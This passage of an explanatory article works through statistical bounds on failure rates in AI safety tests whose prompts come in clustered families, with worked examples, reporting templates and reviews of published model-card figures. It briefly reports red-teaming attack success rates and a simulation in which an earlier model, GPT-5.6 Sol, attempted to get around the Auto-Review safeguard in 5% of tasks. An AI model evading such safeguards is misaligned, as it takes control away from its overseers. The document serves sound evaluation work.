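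Near-duplicate detection and embeddings may group the same test prompts into different families. If a film-script frame is 200 words long and the harmful request inside it is ten, prompts with the same frame share nearly all their text, so near-duplicate detection groups them by frame. It would miss the link between a request and its French translation, which an embedding might well find. When a test set combines each request with several frames, the tester needs to group the prompts both by frame and by request.

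The threshold can change the result more than the method does. Suppose the running example's 200 wordings had lost their template labels. A strict threshold might leave every wording in its own group, which gives a bound of 1.5%. A looser one might produce 60 groups and a bound of 4.9%, and an even looser one might recover the 20 templates and their bound of 13.9%. A threshold loose enough to group prompts by topic might leave five groups and a bound of 45%. Many programs also put two prompts in the same group if a chain of similar prompts connects them, so a small change in the threshold can merge dozens of families.

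If the program splits a family, the tester counts dependent groups as independent and the bound is too low, whereas merging two unrelated families makes the bound higher than necessary but still valid.

The same is true of the design effect, as long as the tester estimates ρ for the groups actually used. With 50 responses per family and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 5.9. Splitting each family in half and keeping the same ρ lowers it to 3.4. Merging unrelated families in pairs doubles the group size but halves the average correlation, so the design effect is still 5.9. A tester who merges families and keeps a borrowed ρ of 0.1 would get a design effect of 10.9.

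A tester can avoid a threshold by treating correlation as something that fades as prompts become less similar. The design effect is 1 plus the sum of a typical response's correlations with all the others, so the tester doesn't need groups to calculate it. Suppose there are 200 prompts with one response each, and each response has a correlation of 0.5 with the responses to the nine most similar prompts and 0.02 with the other 190. The nine similar prompts add 4.5 to the design effect and the other 190 add 3.8, which brings it to 9.3 and the effective sample size to about 22. A threshold that counted only the nine similar prompts would give an effective sample size of about 36.

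To learn how quickly correlation fades as prompts become less similar, the tester again needs data that include failures, for instance from an earlier model. Text alone isn't enough, because Angell and colleagues found that prompts with nearly the same meaning can have very different failure probabilities. Qiu's experiment with MATH-500 also showed that even if the groups explain the variation in scores, that doesn't prove a shared origin.

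Even a labelled set may have the wrong labels. The maths set Qiu used has 250 labelled templates at three levels of difficulty, all derived from 100 original questions. Qiu first divided the templates between pilot and evaluation separately at each level. Of the roughly 35 questions in the pilot, between 28 and 37 reappeared in the evaluation at another level, depending on the split. When Qiu divided the set by original question instead, the results for single attempts hardly changed. For the score that counts any success in 16 attempts, the estimated ρ fell from 0.42 to 0.28, and coverage with ten templates fell from 80% to 76%. Part of this change may have come from having fewer distinct questions in the pilot. For a safety test with the same structure and no failures, counting templates would give a bound of 1.2%, while counting original questions would give 3.0%.

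## Designing and reporting tests with clustered prompts

A developer who wants to claim a failure rate below 1% should work out how large the test must be before anyone writes a prompt. Solving the zero-failure formula for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

The developer needs 299 independent trials without a failure for a target p of 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. Kaur gives the same figures and notes that seven of eight widely used public test sets have at least 299 prompts. The largest has 2,100, so none is big enough for the 0.1% claim.

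That comparison treats every prompt as a separate family. If the prompts come from templates, the number of templates matters more. The table shows how many templates a developer needs if each has ten wordings, the model answers each wording once, and every answer is clean. The table uses the worst-case formula from earlier, which assumes only a value of ρ.

| ρ between wordings of a template | Templates for a bound of 1% | Templates for a bound of 0.1% |
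|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 47 | 461 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 1,500 |
| 0.9 | 269 | 2,695 |
| 1 | 299 | 2,995 |

Adding more wordings to each template hardly changes the lower rows. With many wordings, the developer still needs about 3ρ/p templates, which is 150 for a ρ of 0.5 and a target of 1%. With a ρ of 0.1, unlimited wordings would only reduce the number of templates from 47 to 32.

### Leaving room for a failure

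A plan for exactly 299 trials allows no failures, and even a fairly safe model can easily have one. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% target, gets through 299 independent trials without a failure only 74% of the time. A developer who allows one failure needs 473 trials for the same 1% bound, and the same model passes that test 92% of the time. With clustered prompts, the developer should allow one failing family instead of one failure, since a single bad template can produce many failures.

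The developer has to choose between these rules in advance. Someone who plans for 299 trials, sees one failure and then runs another 174 has two chances to pass. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass in 7.6% of such tests instead of 5%.

Testing successive versions of a model until one passes is a bigger problem. If five versions all fail 1% of the time and each gets a fresh set of 299 trials, the chance that at least one shows no failures is 22%. Reusing the old prompts can be worse, because the developer may have trained the later versions to refuse those prompts in particular. Kaur recommends that developers register the harm categories, target rates, sampling plan and decision rule before testing, as medical researchers do for drug trials.

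Some decisions need more evidence than a 95% bound provides. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks a model is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1% or 0.5%, and who considers deploying the worse model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator should want a result that is 100 times as likely under the lower rate, which takes 915 clean independent responses. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the regulator needs 9,204.

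Comparing two models also takes more prompts. Kaur calculates that each model needs about 3,679 independent prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 0.5% and 1%. Giving both models the same prompts can reduce this number. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' scores on the same questions. A correlation of 0.5 would roughly halve the number of prompts. The correlation may well be lower for rare failures, so a developer shouldn't count on that large a reduction.

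### Splitting a budget between families and responses

Survey statisticians have a classical rule for choosing how many responses to collect from each family. Suppose a new family costs C_f to write and check, and each response costs C_r to generate and grade. A test with G families and m responses per family costs G(C_f + mC_r), and the variance of the observed failure rate is proportional to [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]/G.

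Multiplying the cost by the variance cancels G. The product has one term that grows with m, which is ρC_r × m, and one that shrinks, which is (1 − ρ)C_f/m. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of responses per family is

m = √[(C_f/C_r) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

If a new family costs as much as 20 responses, the rule gives about 13 responses per family at a ρ of 0.1, and 4 or 5 at a ρ of 0.5. The cost ratio could be much lower if a language model writes the templates or people grade the responses. If a new family costs no more than a response, the rule gives three responses per family at a ρ of 0.1 and one at 0.5.

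This rule minimises the variance of an estimated failure rate, not the upper bound after a clean test. The number of responses per family that minimises the bound depends on what the developer assumes about the families. With a cost ratio of 20 and a target of 1%, the best number under the worst-case formula is 14 at a ρ of 0.1 and 4 at 0.5, both close to the classical rule's values. Under the beta-binomial formula, it is about 24 and 10. If the developer counts families and assumes nothing about ρ, a second response to the same family never lowers the bound, so one response per family is best.

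At that cost ratio, the running example's 20 templates cost as much as 400 responses, so with its 1,000 responses the whole test costs as much as 1,400. The next table shows what the developer could have bought instead. It assumes that every response to a template uses a different wording. The running example has repeated samples, so this assumption makes the first design look slightly better than it is.

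| Templates × responses to each | Bound if ρ = 0.1 (worst case) | Bound if ρ = 0.5 (worst case) | Bound from counting templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 50 | 1.6% | 7.5% | 13.9% |
| 42 × 13 | 0.96% | 3.6% | 6.9% |
| 58 × 4 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| 66 × 1 | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% |

The bounds from the second and third designs are lower than the original's in every column, with about half as many responses or fewer. A developer with good evidence that ρ is around 0.1 would choose 42 templates and could barely support a claim of less than 1%. Without such evidence, the developer would do best with 66 templates sampled once each, and would have to accept a bound of 4.4%.

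If a test will produce some failures, the developer can plan its precision from earlier results. Qiu describes a team that can use 100 maths problems and wants the standard deviation of the score to be at most 4 percentage points. Qiu used a pilot to predict a standard deviation of 2.6 points for 100 templates with one problem each, 3.9 for 50 templates with two, 6.4 for 20 with five and 9.1 for ten with ten. The team can use as few as 50 templates, and results from questions outside the pilot confirmed this. If only 20 templates were available, doubling the number of problems from each would lower the standard deviation by about 2%.

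Those predictions had to account for the limited number of templates, and ignoring that limit produced errors of 13% to 35%. A safety tester should make the same correction only if the claim is about a finite list of templates. The number of templates that someone might write from a set of instructions has no such limit.

### When to sample the same prompt many times

For a claim about untested prompts, sampling many families once each is usually the right default. Repeated samples are more useful when the claim is about the tested prompts themselves. For example, a developer who has patched the model against 20 jailbreaks circulating online may want to show that each of them now works less than 1% of the time. That takes 299 clean samples of each, or 5,980 in all. The developer doesn't need to correct for making 20 claims at once, because a single failure on any of the prompts would be enough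 to reject the overall claim.

A tester can also combine the two approaches by sampling many families once and then resampling the prompts that drew borderline answers. This is a sensible way to look for failures, but the extra responses should not be included in the count used to calculate the bound, because the tester chose those prompts after seeing the first answers.

Attackers can retry too, so some developers report how success grows with the number of attempts. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* gives figures for Claude Opus 4.5 under automated attacks that adapt to the model's responses. In coding tasks, the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates for ten and a hundred attempts would be 38% and 99%. The observed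 rates are lower, even though learning from earlier refusals should have pushed them higher. The most likely explanation is that targets differ a great deal, and some fail after a few attempts while others withstand nearly all of them.

The same article reports a 0% success rate for attacks on the model while it operates a computer with extended thinking switched on. The upper bound implied by this result depends on the number of separate attack scenarios, not the number of attempts. With 50 scenarios, for instance, the upper bound on the share of new scenarios in which such an attack would succeed is 5.8%, whether the attacker tried 10 or 200 times in each.

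### What a report should contain

Kaur proposes a reporting template that developers would fill in once for each model and category of harm. It starts with the trial unit, the exact number of trials, and the number of failures counted in the same unit. Next come the number of responses per prompt, ρ, the effective sample size, and two upper bounds, one that ignores clustering and one that allows for it. Other fields cover the test's detection power, how closely the prompts resemble deployment traffic, and how the model performs against kinds of attack the developer held back.

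The reporting template needs two changes for a test like the running example. First, it needs a field for the number of prompt families. Its cluster size is the number of responses to each prompt, five here, so a developer could fill in every field and correct only for the repeated samples. With a ρ of 0.5 between repeats, the developer would report an effective sample size of 333 without mentioning that the prompts came from 20 templates.

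Second, Kaur asks for ρ "estimated from the run, or an upper bound", but a run with no failures can't provide an estimate because the calculation gives 0/0. The developer should instead give bounds for several values of ρ and explain where any preferred value comes from. The main fields might look like this for the running example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trial unit | Template, because the claim is about new templates |
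| Prompt families | 20 templates |
| Prompts and samples | 10 wordings of each template, 5 samples of each wording |
| Failures | 0 in 1,000 responses, so 0 in 20 templates |
| ρ between wordings of a template | Unknown |
| Bound that ignores clustering | 0.30% |
| Bound that allows for clustering | 2.3% if ρ = 0.1, 7.5% if ρ = 0.5, 13.9% with no assumption |

The 2.3% and 7.5% figures come from the worst-case formula with one response to each wording, which is why 2.3% is higher than the 1.6% in the budget table.

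A report should also give the grader's error rate. If the grader detects only 80% of harmful responses, the bound from counting templates rises from 13.9% to 17.4%.

Kaur argues that developers already hold all the data the template requires. They do have the counts and the design, which they can publish with no extra work. But Kaur seems too optimistic about ρ and about an attack's success rate against a model known to be dangerous, because measuring these usually takes separate tests.

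### What developers publish

The nine disclosures in Kaur's audit, including the Claude 2 card, fell far short of this template. Only one result was reported with an exact numerator and denominator, and none was reported with its dependence structure. More recent documents are better in some respects.

Anthropic reported harmless response rates for Claude Opus 4.1 of 98.45% ± 0.46% in standard mode, 99.06% ± 0.36% with extended thinking, and 98.76% ± 0.29% overall. If these are 95% margins, the first two match the ordinary formula for roughly 2,800 independent responses in each mode. The overall margin matches the result of treating the two modes as independent halves of one test, because √(0.46² + 0.36²)/2 is 0.29.

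If both modes answered the same prompts, which seems likely, that margin is too narrow for a claim about new prompts, because a request that gets a harmful answer in one mode is probably more likely to get one in the other. The overall margin would be 0.36 points if the correlation between the two rates were 0.5, and 0.41 points if it were perfect. Any shared templates could widen all three margins.

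Claude Opus 4.5 gave harmless answers to 99.78% of rule-breaking requests, and *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on its system card, calls the test saturated, meaning that scores are now too high to tell models apart. If the test had about 5,500 responses, the remaining 0.22% would be about 12 failures. These would be fairly good evidence of a low failure rate elsewhere if they came from 12 unrelated requests, but if they all came from one template, there would be much more doubt about how many other templates also produce failures.

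An average over categories can hide a high failure rate in one of them. According to *Section 8*, a set of third-party notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model answered 97.84% of rule-breaking requests harmlessly but failed more than a quarter of the time on requests about illegal and controlled substances. The notes list 5,000 prompts per category for the standard test and mention seven languages. Suppose a category's 5,000 prompts were about 714 requests, each in all seven languages. If the model had no failures in that category, the upper bound on its failure rate for new requests would be 0.42%, whereas counting every prompt as independent would give 0.06%.

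The companion notes in *Section 4a* describe an audit of the same model with 2,300 simulated sessions across about 1,150 scenarios. Because the notes include both numbers, a reader can calculate the bound either way. If some behaviour never appeared, the upper bound on its rate would be 0.13% counting sessions and 0.26% counting scenarios. With only about two sessions per scenario, counting scenarios instead of sessions at most doubles the bound, unless the scenarios themselves share a source.

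The zero count for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a review by the analyst firm Futurum, describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Astra made no attempts to get around Auto-Review, one of Codex's safeguards, compared with 5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If the denominator is all 54,000 tasks and they are independent, the upper bound is 0.006%. But the safeguard may have come into play in far fewer tasks. If it came into play in 1,000 independent tasks, the bound is 0.30%. If those 1,000 tasks came from 50 software projects and tasks within each project all behave alike, the bound is 5.8%.

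OpenAI expanded the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September 2026, six days after publication, to warn that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The warning is right, but an upper bound on the failure rate, with the trial unit stated, would be more useful for deciding whether the model is reliable enough.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also describes tests on challenging requests from production traffic and human red-teamers. These requests are probably closer to real attacks than most public benchmarks, but they also form clusters, even without templates. One red-teamer may send dozens of variations on the same trick, so a tester should record who wrote each prompt and treat prompts by the same writer as a possible family.

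### Official guidance and the Inspect software

Government bodies have begun to publish statistical advice for people who test language models, though most of it concerns tests of ability. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency NIST, presents AI 800-3, which distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy". These correspond to the tested-set rate and the population rate in a safety test. NIST tells evaluators to state which one they mean, and finds that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

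NIST also recommends generalized linear mixed models, which estimate how much results vary between questions and how much between repeated answers to the same question. Two sets of reasoning problems show why this is useful. The tested models averaged about 83% on both. On the first set, which uses small tables of data, they answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On the second, about logical fallacies, their answers to the same question varied more, but their scores differed less from question to question. Repeated samples therefore add more information on the second set.

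A tester could add a third component to such a model for prompt templates, but would still need outside information after a clean test.

A second NIST publication, AI 800-2, covers how to choose, run and report automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented it in January 2026 as a draft of voluntary practices, open for comment until the end of March. Ten governments and government bodies, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, then drew on it for joint guidance to outside evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to prefer varied test items, so that a quirk shared by many items is less likely to affect the result, and to balance the number of items and trials against their budget. This advice also suits safety tests,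 but the document excludes refusal tests, red-teaming and the interpretation of results, so a developer with a zero-failure count will have to look elsewhere for a method.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) maintains Inspect, an open-source program that many testers use to run tests on language models. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* documentation, testers can name a cluster variable when they request a standard error or a confidence interval. For yes-or-no scores, UK AISI recommends the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%. If testers name a cluster variable, Inspect calculates this interval from an effective sample size, much like the survey intervals that Franco and colleagues studied.

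By default, Inspect averages repeated samples of the same prompt into one score before calculating most metrics. In the running example, this would leave 200 scores instead of 1,000, and the upper end of the two-sided Wilson interval would be 1.9%. Without averaging, it would be 0.38%. With or without averaging, Inspect accounts for the templates only if the tester records a template for each prompt and asks for clustering. UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations*, a guide for people who contribute tests, sets accuracy and its standard error as the minimum for yes-or-no outcomes, so a tester who follows only the minimum would leave out the clustering.

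Asking for clustering doesn't help with a test that has no failures, because the clustered standard error is then zero. Any upper bound has to come from a special rule, which the software's documentation doesn't describe. The safest course is to calculate the bound separately as 1 − 0.05^(1/G), where G is the number of families. Adding a software warning for when every score is the same would probably prevent many mistakes.

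*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of the research on uncertainty in these tests, concludes that the necessary statistical tools already exist but that adoption is uneven.

### A claim for the running example

On the strength of its 1,000 clean responses, the developer might have written that "the model's failure rate is below 0.3%, with 95% confidence". A claim that the test supports is longer:

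> Our grader found no harmful answers in 1,000 responses. We wrote 20 templates from a published set of instructions, worded each in ten ways and sampled each wording five times. With 95% confidence, the model's average failure rate on these 200 prompts is at most 0.30%. For new templates that other people write from the same instructions, it is at most 13.9%. The second limit would fall to 7.5% if the correlation between wordings of a template were no higher than 0.5, and to 2.3% if it were no higher than 0.1, but we have not measured that correlation. These figures assume the grader misses no harmful answers, and they do not apply to users who adapt their prompts to the model's refusals.
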